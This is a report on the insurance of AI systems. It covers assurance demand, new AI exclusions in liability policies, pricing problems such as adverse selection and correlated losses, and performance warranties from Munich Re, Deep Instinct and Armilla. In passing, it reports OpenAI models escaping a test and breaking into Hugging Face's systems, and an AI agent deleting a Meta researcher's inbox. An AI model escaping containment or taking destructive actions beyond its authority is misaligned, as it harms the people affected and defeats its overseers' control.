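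But better information wouldn't solve all of buyers' problems. The techUK workshop found that they lacked both the knowledge and the leverage to demand more from suppliers. Imperial College London found that a lack of funding, slow procurement and confusion about what assurers were offering held back demand for assurance in British defence and security. Organisations there had strong reasons to want assurance, including the risk of very damaging errors and the need to check suppliers' claims. That suggests that awareness of the risks isn't enough without the budget and time to act on it.

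The Partnership also assumes that the assurance on sale is worth more than buyers are paying for it. Some of it probably is, but an employer that pays for a fairness assessment today may get a verdict based on a measure the assessor chose, about a version of the tool that the supplier will replace within months. An employer that declines to buy such an assessment isn't necessarily uninformed. The Partnership partly accepts this, since it expects demand to grow as the quality of assurance improves.

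Cost is a further obstacle when many customers use the same product. If one employer pays $30,000 to have the screening tool assessed and the screening firm fixes a fault as a result, every other customer benefits without paying, so each employer has some reason to wait for another to go first. The screening firm could pay for the assessment and spread the cost across all its customers, but the assessor would then be working for the company whose product it was judging.

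## Insurers' exclusion of AI from business policies

An employer that settles a discrimination claim for $2 million and recovers only $20,000 from the screening firm will probably turn to its own insurer. Until recently, business policies rarely mentioned AI. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers absorbed AI losses under ordinary policies because the wording didn't exclude them. Coverage lawyers call this unstated coverage "silent AI".

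Silent cover is risky for both sides. The insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the policyholder can't be sure it's covered until someone makes a claim. CSIS cites a social media case in which a Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend the company against thousands of claims that its products were addictive.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their business policies. The screening firm can persuade a doubtful customer with better evidence, but a blanket exclusion applies however good the evidence is.

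### What a general liability policy covers

Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance pays when a business is legally responsible for certain kinds of harm to other people, and it usually covers the business's legal defence too. The standard American policy has two main parts. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, such as a customer's broken leg or a neighbour's flooded office. Coverage B is for personal and advertising injury, which includes libel. Exclusions in the policy narrow this coverage, and an insurer can add more of them through endorsements, which are short forms attached to the policy.

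Most American insurers build their policies on standard wording from Verisk, a data company. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", describes three optional endorsements for generative AI that Verisk made available in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

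| Exclusion | Policies it changes | Claims it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
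| Berkley's exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Claims based on any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI |

If the screening tool's written summary of an application wrongly states that the applicant lost a job for theft, she could sue the screening firm for libel. Coverage B would ordinarily apply, but either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would remove it. If a builder uses a language model to calculate the load on a balcony and the balcony falls on someone, CG 40 47 would remove cover for the injury, but CG 40 48 would not.

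Verisk defines generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. The definition does not distinguish between companies that build a model and those that rent one. It probably covers the screening tool, since a language model reads the résumés and produces the scores. It is less clear whether the definition covers an older tool that only calculates a number from keywords.

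The words "arising out of" may cause more disputes. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) points out that the exclusion depends on a connection to AI, however little of the work AI did. A contractor who used AI for only one estimate on a job might lose cover for a later claim to which that estimate contributed. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), says no leading court case has yet settled how remote the connection can be.

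### Berkley's wording and the hiring claim

Berkley's exclusion applies to AI of every kind, and an allegation is enough to trigger it. It also excludes claims about a company's policies and procedures for AI, and about its failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated. If shareholders sued the screening firm's directors for supervising the tool badly, well-kept governance records wouldn't restore the firm's coverage.

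CSIS argues that a plaintiff's lawyer could cause a defendant to lose cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. The exclusion's wording seems to allow that, but a plaintiff who wants to be paid has good reason to keep the defendant insured, so many lawyers would leave AI out if they could. Derek Mobley couldn't have left it out of his case against Workday, because he was suing over the screening software.

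Verisk's forms matter less for that kind of case. A claim that an AI hiring tool discriminated would more likely fall under employment practices liability insurance than general liability, according to *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* by the law firm Fenwick. The employer would claim on that policy, while the screening firm would probably claim on its technology errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in products and services. Fenwick reports that broad exclusions like Berkley's have also appeared in employment practices policies, and that some technology insurers are declining to cover AI outputs. An employer whose general liability policy has no AI exclusion could therefore still have no cover for a discrimination claim.

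An insurer can also narrow cover without using the word "exclusion". Fenwick describes changes to definitions, to the basic promise to pay and to the questions on application forms. Because insurers alter each kind of policy separately, a business can have a loss that none of its policies covers.

CSIS reproduces a chart that the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, adapted from work by the broker Aon. The chart compares 14 types of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it marks 13 as available, nine as limited and 90 as excluded. A business needs only one policy that covers a given loss, and most kinds of policy were never meant to cover most kinds of loss, so CSIS is too gloomy in calling the chart a map of what insurance doesn't cover. For example, cover for discrimination by AI hiring tools is still available under employment practices insurance,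 according to the chart. It is more worrying that some AI risks have no cover under any of the eight kinds of insurance.

### Filings, approvals and actual use

American insurers generally have to file new policy wording with each state's insurance regulator. More than 60 insurance groups filed AI exclusions in 2026, most of them using Verisk's forms, according to CSIS. These groups include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG.

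Two published approval rates differ, but both suggest that states rarely reject insurers' requests. According to an April report in The Information, cited by CSIS, states had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The data firm Insuraviews found that states had approved just over 41% of filings from 1 January to 21 April and rejected less than 1%, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. The two counts used different samples, and many of the filings in the second were probably still pending. In some states, an insurer can use a form if the regulator doesn't reject it in time. When regulators did object, their reasons included overly broad wording, missing definitions and conflicts with state AI laws.

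Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level filing records by 31 July, up from none a year earlier, and 2,369 of them were in force. An insurer that files one form in 40 states creates 40 records, so this isn't a count of insurers. Nor is it a count of policies, although Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, cites it under a headline that suggests otherwise. (The "ISO" there is a Verisk business, not the body behind ISO/IEC 42001.)

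Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. In July, Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Big "I" describes a filed form as a "back-pocket tool" that an insurer may save for its riskiest customers. Filings also cover only part of the market, because surplus lines insurers, which specialise in unusual risks, can mostly use new wording without state approval. Some of these insurers excluded AI before Verisk's forms became available.

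About 40% of the AI exclusions that Insuraviews found were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once the underlying policy has reached its limit. A business with one of these exclusions may still have cover for a small AI claim but not for a very large one.

On 10 July, Verisk confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents, which can take actions such as moving money or changing software with little supervision. CSIS calls these exclusions "drafted" in one place and only under consideration in another, so they may not appear soon. Since today's agents run on language models, the existing definition of generative AI may already include them. New wording could still settle doubts in other policies. For example, after OpenAI models escaped a test in July and broke into Hugging Face's systems, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised them to check how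 their cyber policies define a "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover a rogue agent's actions.

Insurers also have commercial reasons not to exclude AI. McMullin expects some to charge more for AI risks instead, because customers may reject a policy that leaves out something they use every day. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warns of "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers have a reason to oppose exclusions because they are paid to find cover for clients, but policyholders' lawyers have raised the same concern.

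### Why insurers are retreating

Insurers set prices by estimating how often customers will have losses and how large the losses will be. They also need to tell careful customers from careless ones, which is hard when customers know much more about their own AI than insurers do.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 makers of hiring tools. Fifty test every release and will average $10,000 each in claims a year, while the other fifty don't and will average $50,000. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge every firm at least $30,000 a year to break even. Many of the careful firms find this too expensive and leave. The average claim among the remaining firms then rises towards $50,000, so the insurer has to raise its price. Economists call this adverse selection. Moral hazard is another problem, which begins after the sale, when a firm stops testing its releases because the insurer will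 pay for any mistakes.

The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in mid-2025. It concluded that most answers rested on opinion, not data, and that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites the survey alongside one by Deloitte. Nearly half of the Lloyd's respondents thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses told Deloitte they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Underwriters may be too trusting, but the two surveys asked different questions, and a business can manage a chatbot adequately without being ready for agents.

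Loss data are also scarce. Lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, a company that sells AI cover, but the percentage is so large mainly because there were few lawsuits at the start. Many cases settle privately, and years can pass between an incident and a payment.

The amounts CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy, to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement. Between them are the $25 million the engineering firm Arup lost to a deepfake fraud and the $110 million a plaintiff is seeking from Google for defamation. CSIS attributes all four to systems confidently producing false content. But criminals used AI to deceive Arup's staff, and Anthropic's settlement concerned books it had copied, not anything its model said. Underwriters would do better to price these risks separately,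 though that would leave even less data for each.

Many customers may also suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about ten claims, or $10 million, and will rarely have more than 20. Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same language model, and the only risk is a 1% chance of a fault in that model that causes each of them a $1 million loss. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but there is now a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The insurer would need far more capital to sell the same cover, and adding customers who use the same model would increase the possible loss further.

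Real losses would fall somewhere between these extremes. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, but a fault in a shared model wouldn't harm every customer equally. The screening firm's own instructions and cut-off affect who gets through, and recruiters at some employers would notice a sudden change. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) adds that under silent cover, insurers haven't modelled this concentration.

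### The Geneva Association's assessment

In October 2025 the Geneva Association assessed generative AI against nine criteria for an insurable risk that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, had published in 1982. Five concern the losses: whether they happen at random, how large they could get, how large they are on average, how often they occur, and whether the customer knows much more than the insurer. Two concern whether the insurer can charge enough and offer useful limits, and the last two concern whether the cover is consistent with public policy and the law.

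According to CSIS, generative AI failed three criteria, had significant problems with five and passed one. Two of the failures were on maximum possible loss and the gap in information. The third is loss frequency in CSIS's summary but average loss in its main discussion. The difference matters because an insurer that knew how often claims occurred but not what they cost could still offer some cover by limiting each payment.

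For the same report, the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. More than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. People tend to say in surveys that they would pay more than they actually do, and a 10% higher premium may not be enough. Still, demand for cover seems stronger than demand for independent assessment, which Partnership on AI found disappointing.

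### What insurers ask for at renewal

Most business policies last a year, so an insurer can ask for proof at each renewal. TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises* reports that underwriters of directors' and officers' cover are paying closer attention to five things. The screening firm could answer each with very different kinds of material.

| What underwriters look at | Statement of intent | Evidence |
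|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | A policy that makes the board responsible for AI | Minutes of a meeting where the board discussed the tool's test results |
| Public disclosures | A website promise that the tool is fair | Records that support each public claim |
| Risk registers | A list of risks and planned safeguards | Dated entries showing what the firm did about each risk |
| Model testing | A commitment to test every release | Recall for men and women on the 2,000 applications, with the versions tested |
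| Controls on third parties | A clause requiring the AI company to give notice of updates | Results of the firm's own checks after each update |

These underwriters are interested in boards and disclosures because they mainly worry that someone will sue the directors, perhaps over exaggerated claims about AI. An insurer that covers the tool's mistakes would care most about the test results. It couldn't set a price from them alone, because they show that the tool misses 40% of qualified women but not how many of those women will sue or how much they will win.

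Insurers and brokers also ask companies structured questions about their AI governance. Underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, do so as a condition of cover, according to CSIS. In July 2026, Aon launched a diagnostic that rates how mature a company's AI governance is. It relies on information that the client supplies, so a company that overstates its controls could get a flattering score, although Reinsurance News calls the diagnostic an independent assessment.

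A statement of intent can matter more on an insurance application than on a customer's questionnaire, because an insurer may be able to refuse a claim or cancel the policy over an important false answer. This gives the screening firm a reason to be honest. But if the insurer checks the answer only after a loss, the firm may learn too late that it has no cover.

Insurers also need records that show what happened. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes an AI agent that deleted a Meta researcher's inbox, and it wasn't easy to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Sparse records and unpredictable behaviour make such a risk hard to price, and would also make it hard to decide whether an exclusion applies.

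### The proposals in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed plan for making AI agents insurable. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and ties its cover to a certificate called AIUC-1. The 36 other contributors include three of his colleagues and people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, and Fathom, a non-profit that promotes government-licensed verifiers of AI. Contributors other than Trout do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

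Its best-known figure, from an Aon fact sheet, is that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. It is hard to see how anyone could have measured this precisely, since Trout and colleagues also quote a remark that many insurers don't know how exposed they are because they don't ask. It is still plausible that most of the exposure is silent, because policies that expressly cover agents are new and most older ones don't mention them.

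PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry think the warnings are overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Rosanes's *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that AIUC has a commercial interest in the growth of AI insurance. But Trout and colleagues also report findings that make AI look safer. By their estimate, incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over that period. They warn that the data are noisy and that the worst incidents seem to be getting more serious.

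The plan has eight parts: incident data, models of large shared losses, standards, contract wording, customer evaluation, pricing, monitoring, and incident and claims handling. The parts on evaluation and pricing would change what the screening firm has to prove. Past losses are a poor guide to a technology that changes every few months, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to use audits, performance tests and simulated attacks, repeat them during the policy, and factor the results into the price. Such tests can reveal differences between models of similar ability. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from such models, the results varied dramatically, apparently because of the developers' safeguards.

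They also want to reduce the variety of questionnaires and evidence requirements. Under their plan, industry bodies would write standard application forms, and an underwriter could use an existing audit report to speed up its work. This would help the screening firm reuse its evidence with several insurers. The insurers would still disagree about price, but they wouldn't each have to start their assessments from scratch.

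To limit shared losses, Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the model. This would help the screening firm much less than their other recommendations. The firm could buy a policy that expressly covered AI and still have no cover if the fault lay in its rented language model. The exclusion resembles a SOC 2 report that carves out a supplier, except that the firm would bear the loss. The insurer would also need detailed logs to tell whether a bad score came from the model or the firm's own instructions.

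To improve the data, Trout and colleagues propose a shared industry database and an anonymous, voluntary one at the US standards agency NIST, modelled on the system pilots use to report near misses. They also want the government to require disclosure of severe incidents. CSIS supports a similar combination, with compulsory reporting of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. AI incidents should generally be easier to share than cyber incidents, because reporting that a company's AI invented a refund policy helps attackers less than describing a security hole. Insurers may still refuse to share their loss data, because keeping it private can give them an advantage in pricing.

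Both also propose requiring insurers to state whether their policies cover AI losses. In July 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, phasing in the requirement from January 2020. A similar order for AI would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but businesses without cover would know that before a loss.

### Whether insurers will enforce good practice

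Trout and colleagues and CSIS both hope that insurance will make AI safer. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to find out which safeguards work and to charge less to customers who use them. For example, from the 1980s, American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled claims data and used them to develop safer practices, which insurers rewarded with premium cuts of 15 to 25%. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The shared data probably weren't the only cause, but specialists regard them as a major one.

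Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the history of cyber insurance in 2025, conclude that it did little to improve security. Insurers first sold narrow cyber policies in the late 1990s, excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies over the following years, and had built a sizeable separate market by the late 2010s. According to CSIS's summary of the study, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, made shallow demands of their customers and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance more attacks.

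Competition is a large part of the problem. If one insurer requires a fairness test before covering the screening firm and another asks only for a short questionnaire, the firm will be tempted by the second, especially if both charge the same. Before launching its AI policy, Testudo promised not to require invasive, time-consuming audits. That appeals to busy customers but does little to enforce good practice.

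Cyber insurers eventually agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires users to provide something beyond a password to log in. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers had insisted on such controls earlier, they could have reduced the surge in ransomware that raised prices in 2020 and 2021. Multi-factor authentication helps almost every customer, and an underwriter can check fairly easily whether a company uses it. Insurers still have no equivalent control that they could all demand for hiring tools.

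Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears of uninsurable AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. Their prediction that businesses will be able to buy cover is compatible with Schwarcz and Wolff's doubt that buying it will make businesses more careful. The history of cyber insurance gives some support to both views.

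CSIS replies that its proposals would be worthwhile even if Abraham and Sharkey were right, because it expects better incident data and independent verification to create the market years sooner. It also proposes a government backstop for catastrophic losses, which it says would cost nothing if never used. That claim is too strong, because companies and insurers may take more risks if they expect the government to pay for the worst outcomes. CSIS itself cites evidence that the American backstop for terrorism insurance has had this effect.

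Fathom funded the CSIS paper, as the paper discloses, and one of the paper's four recommendations is to license the kind of verifiers that Fathom promotes. The paper's case for verification is reasonable, since insurers clearly lack information. Its judgement that this lack of information is the most fundamental obstacle warrants more caution. Even if a licensed verifier assured an insurer that the screening firm tests its tool properly, a fault in a shared language model could still produce a thousand claims at once.

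CSIS also argues that for many, perhaps most, businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. This is true of oil tankers, which can't dock without insurance, but less true of computing. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers only 1 to 10% of cyber losses across the economy, yet companies still use computers. An employer might likewise keep using the screening tool without insurance, despite the risk of being sued.

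Insuraviews expects AI exclusions to split into two types. Some would remain absolute, while others would restore cover for AI that the policyholder has disclosed and an outsider can audit. Under the second type, the screening firm's records could determine whether it had cover. The firm would then have a much stronger reason to produce good evidence than under an absolute exclusion, but the insurer would still have to say what evidence it would accept.

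## Insurance against a model performing worse than promised

Some insurers produce the evidence themselves, which avoids arguments about what to accept. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018 and now sells this cover as aiSure. The insurer and the customer agree on a performance measure and a threshold. Munich Re examines the model and its test data, and the policy pays for losses if the model falls short of the threshold. Few customers bought the policy at first, according to *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022), and Munich Re formed a dedicated team only in 2021.

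### How aiSure works

Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* describes three kinds of cover. An AI vendor can insure a guarantee to its customers, for example that its software will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. A business can insure itself against failures of its own AI, such as a carmaker's automated inspections starting to miss too many defects. The third kind covers lawsuits over discrimination, and Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives screening job applications as an example.

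The performance threshold differs from customer to customer, and the insurer Mosaic, which sells aiSure cover of up to €15 million, writes it into each policy, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*. A vendor might guarantee that its property valuations will be within 10% of the sale price, or that its inspection system will find 95% of defects. An insurer and its customer have to define the accuracy they expect so that they know who owes money, whereas EU lawmakers could leave "appropriate" accuracy undefined.

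Some triggers are less exact. Munich Re also describes a bank whose policy would pay if its AI overvalued a house through a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Two valuers could easily disagree about whether a human would have made the same mistake.

Munich Re first assesses how the developer gathers data and trains, monitors and updates the model. It then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation by a Munich Re underwriter, lists stress tests and the variation in results over time and between subsets of the data. A more accurate and stable model gets a lower premium.

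This insurance requires records that match predictions with outcomes, and the résumé-screening firm has few of them. If recruiters read only the résumés above the cut-off, nobody finds out how many qualified women the tool rejected. The firm would have to pay recruiters to read a sample of the rejected résumés.

### Deep Instinct's guarantee

In 2021 the cybersecurity company Deep Instinct began offering a guarantee, insured by Munich Re, that its software would rarely mistake harmless files for malware. According to Deep Instinct's *Two Industry-leading Warranties Support a Unique Customer Promise* (2021), Munich Re's specialists spent a week at the company's research centre in Tel Aviv examining its data, model, training process and how it decided on updates.

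Deep Instinct's published contract allows 0.1 false alarms per device per quarter. A customer can claim only if the software exceeds that limit in two consecutive quarters. Deep Instinct then pays a quarter of one device's annual fee for each false alarm above the limit, up to 150% of the customer's total annual fees.

Suppose a customer pays $40 a year for each of 10,000 devices, or $400,000 in all, and its limit is 1,000 false alarms a quarter. If the software raises 1,400 false alarms in each of two consecutive quarters, the payment for a quarter is 400 × $10, or $4,000. That is probably less than the customer spent investigating the extra alarms.

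The guarantee is still far more precise than most of the suppliers' answers on the GovAI Coalition's FactSheets. But it covers only false alarms, so software that never raised an alarm would meet it. Deep Instinct's separate ransomware warranty, worth up to $3 million, gave the company a reason not to make the software too lenient.

The customer also depends heavily on Deep Instinct, which decides whether its own product has underperformed. The insurer must approve any payment, but the customer isn't insured under the policy and can't claim from the insurer directly.

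### Armilla's policies

Armilla sells performance warranties and liability insurance for AI, backed by insurers and reinsurers such as Chaucer and Swiss Re. One of its clients, MKIII, has 11 employees and a model that predicts which borrowers will default on loans from credit unions and small banks. Armilla tested the model's accuracy, fairness and robustness, and its warranty pays for verified losses if accuracy falls below the level Armilla confirmed (Armilla AI, 2025). Munich Re insures the same model.

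| Cover | What triggers payment | What it pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Instinct's guarantee, insured by Munich Re | Too many false alarms in two consecutive quarters | A quarter of one device's annual fee per excess alarm | 150% of annual fees |
| aiSure, sold through Mosaic | The model misses the accuracy its vendor guaranteed | What the vendor owes under the guarantee | Up to €15 million |
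| Armilla's warranty for MKIII | Accuracy falls below the level Armilla verified | Verified losses | Not in Armilla's announcement |

According to Lucas's *AI makes mistakes?*, the insurance for MKIII's customers covers only "excess errors". It pays when borrowers default more often than predicted because of the model's mistakes, but not when the cause is higher interest rates or a weaker economy.

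Telling these causes apart could be difficult. Suppose the model predicts 200 defaults and 320 occur, while defaults on similar loans elsewhere rise by 40%. The economy would account for 80 of the extra defaults and the model for the other 40, but only if everyone agreed on which loans were similar. Munich Re's *aiSure* page lists "shifts in borrower behavior" among the causes of loss its MKIII cover includes, and a recession shifts borrowers' behaviour. The exact policy wording would matter a great deal, but Munich Re's *Case Study* of MKIII includes neither the wording nor the threshold.

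Armilla's liability insurance, launched with backing from Lloyd's in April 2025, covers claims that others make against a business because of its AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the publicity for 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that Armilla emphasised hallucinations (content that a model makes up) and broader liability, while Munich Re emphasised model performance. The researchers warn that publicity is not policy wording, and that they would have counted much less AI cover if they had required proof from the wording. Limits are also modest across the specialist market. CSIS puts the highest at $25 million to $50 million per policyholder.

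### How many test cases a guarantee needs

Suppose the screening firm adds a feature that reads a résumé and reports whether the applicant holds a current nursing licence. Hospitals can check the answer in an official register, so it is clear what counts as an error. The firm wants to guarantee an error rate under 3%.

It tests 1,000 résumés and finds 20 errors, a rate of 2%. Another 1,000 would probably give a slightly different rate. The 95% interval, the range of true error rates reasonably compatible with the test, runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%, so the test does not yet show that the guarantee will be met. If the true rate were 3%, about one such test in 30 would still find 20 errors or fewer.

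More test cases narrow the range. The approximate margin on either side of the observed rate is:

margin = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of cases)

With 1,000 cases and a 2% error rate, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. Narrowing it to 0.25 percentage points takes about 12,000 cases, because halving the margin requires four times as many.

A test with no failures leaves some doubt too. If the feature makes no errors in 3,000 cases, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.1% (roughly three divided by the number of cases). But over 100,000 uses, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100 failures. An insurer could tolerate that if each failure cost $200, but not if each cost $1 million.

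This uncertainty makes the insurance more expensive. Imagine that hospitals check 100,000 résumés a year and the policy pays $200 for every error above 3%. At the observed rate of 2%, the insurer would pay nothing. A cautious underwriter might instead charge as if the true rate were at the top of the interval:

100,000 × (3.1% − 3%) × $200 = $20,000

If the firm tested 12,000 résumés and still found a 2% error rate, the top of the interval would be about 2.3%, and this charge would disappear. The firm could compare the saving with the cost of checking another 11,000 résumés. A real insurer would consider the whole range of possible rates and add its expenses, its profit and the cost of holding capital.

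In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), from Munich Re and Oxford, present a more formal way to estimate risk cautiously for models that predict a number, such as a house price. They estimate the probability that the true value will fall outside a chosen range around the prediction, and prove that their estimate is not lower than the real probability. Like the simpler calculation, this method assumes that future cases resemble the test cases.

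### When the estimate stops holding

The assumption can fail even if nobody changes the model. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 test résumés were typed files, with an error rate of 1%, and 200 were scans, with an error rate of 6%. That makes 20 errors, or 2% overall. At a hospital where half the résumés are scans, the error rate would be 3.5%, and the firm would break its guarantee. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift.

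Under concept drift, the inputs look the same but the right answers change. If a state stopped recognising nursing licences from elsewhere, a résumé that was once correctly classed as showing a valid licence might no longer qualify. Prosiegel presents both kinds of change as central to insuring AI performance.

Insurers can reduce the first problem by restricting where the guarantee applies. Michael Berger of Munich Re told the AI research firm Emerj that the insurer can't guarantee performance if a client uses a model outside the agreed specifications. Deep Instinct's eligibility rules (2021) required special approval for customers with tools for writing software on more than 20% of their devices. The rules don't include a reason, but a malware detector would probably raise more false alarms over newly written programs it had never seen.

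The customer's settings also affect the insurer's risk. *Algorithmic Insurance*, a 2021 academic study, shows how operational choices determine a model's exposure to very large losses. The screening firm's insurer would therefore want to know each employer's cut-off as well as the model's accuracy.

A model update is a more direct problem, because the 1,000 cases are evidence only about the version the firm tested. Deep Instinct's guarantee still continued through updates, as long as customers installed each new model within 30 days. Munich Re had examined the update process, and the guarantee covered results in use, whichever version produced them. A customer can therefore still have a right to payment when the test results the insurer relied on to offer cover no longer apply to the model in use.

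Finally, the calculation assumes that errors are independent. Suppose the 1,000 résumés came in 200 groups of five, each group sharing a template, and the feature always got a whole group right or wrong. The 20 errors would then amount to four errors among 200 groups, and the interval would widen to about 0.8% to 5%. This concern is realistic because, as Munich Re points out, a model tends to repeat a mistake until someone corrects it. The same repetition across many policyholders could cause the simultaneous losses that insurers worry about with shared models.

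### Extending the method to generative AI

The nursing-licence feature is relatively easy to insure because it has one task, a right answer and a fairly predictable cost per error. An open-ended assistant might draft a rejection letter in one conversation and give legal advice in the next. A single error rate would mean very little for such an assistant, because nobody can list everything users will ask, many questions have several acceptable answers, and a bad answer may cost nothing or lead to a lawsuit.

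Munich Re treats a hallucination as another kind of model error, but Berger told Computer Weekly that generative AI requires more detailed analysis than conventional AI. The company deals with this by making an open-ended system more like a narrow one. The developer must choose a single task, restrict the questions and format the system accepts, and define what counts as false or harmful output. It then tests the system on a representative sample of those inputs, or tests it continuously with human feedback if suitable test data are too sensitive to share.

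Munich Re takes the same approach to bias. It wants the parties to agree on a fairness measure and a threshold, which for the purposes of the policy would settle the disagreement between the two assessors of the screening tool. A court could use a different measure, so Munich Re accepts that a model's user could lose a discrimination case even if the model meets the agreed threshold.

Munich Re requires closer monitoring when the product depends on another company's model. If that model gets worse, the insurer may change the threshold or the price, or pause the cover. A pause would protect Munich Re from a risk it hadn't priced, but it could leave the screening firm uninsured just when an update to the model had made errors more likely.

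Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that an insurer of AI agents must also consider what the system has authority to do. A model that drafts a payment for someone to approve is a smaller risk than the same model with permission to send the money. Zhu therefore expects performance warranties to be only one layer of insurance for agents, alongside cyber and liability cover. Insurers also need to know how agents respond to deliberate attacks, which an ordinary sample of past cases may not include.

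### What other people can learn from the policy

Insurers normally keep their assessments confidential, so a customer usually learns only that a policy exists and perhaps what the vendor guarantees. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks that warranties and proof of insurance can help young AI companies show wary business customers that their products are good. In a Deep Instinct announcement (2021), a Munich Re executive called the insured guarantee "a strong signal of trust". Trout and the executive both work for companies that sell such insurance, but the argument is reasonable, because an insurer that may have to pay for a model's failures has a reason to assess it carefully.

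However, an insured model isn't necessarily accurate. Michael von Gablenz of Munich Re told the *Financial Times* that the company is comfortable insuring error rates "from very low to high" and reflects them in the premium. Customers don't normally see the premium, so a published threshold is more informative, especially if the payment for missing it is large enough to matter to the vendor.

For some customers, a payout is nearly as good as proof that the model works. MKIII's co-founder says the insurance has helped lenders reduce the capital they must hold against loans, a benefit they can value without understanding the model. Munich Re asks why a customer would run a lengthy trial "when the outcome is insured". A hospital would still have reason to run one, because $200 would not make up for hiring an unlicensed nurse. A regulator also needs to know whether a product meets the law, which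 a promise to compensate the buyer doesn't show.

The assessment would be more useful to another insurer. Armilla's evaluation of MKIII helped the company obtain cover from several reinsurers, so one assessment can serve more than one party bearing the risk. But Munich Re evaluated the same model for itself, according to CSIS. Munich Re has also worked on CertAI, a separate validation service meant to provide proof that clients, investors and supervisory authorities could use. Fraunhofer IAIS describes it as checking fairness, transparency, robustness and other qualities. A company whose model Munich Re already insures may therefore need another assessment to persuade anyone else.

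## AIUC-1: a certificate for AI agents tied to insurance

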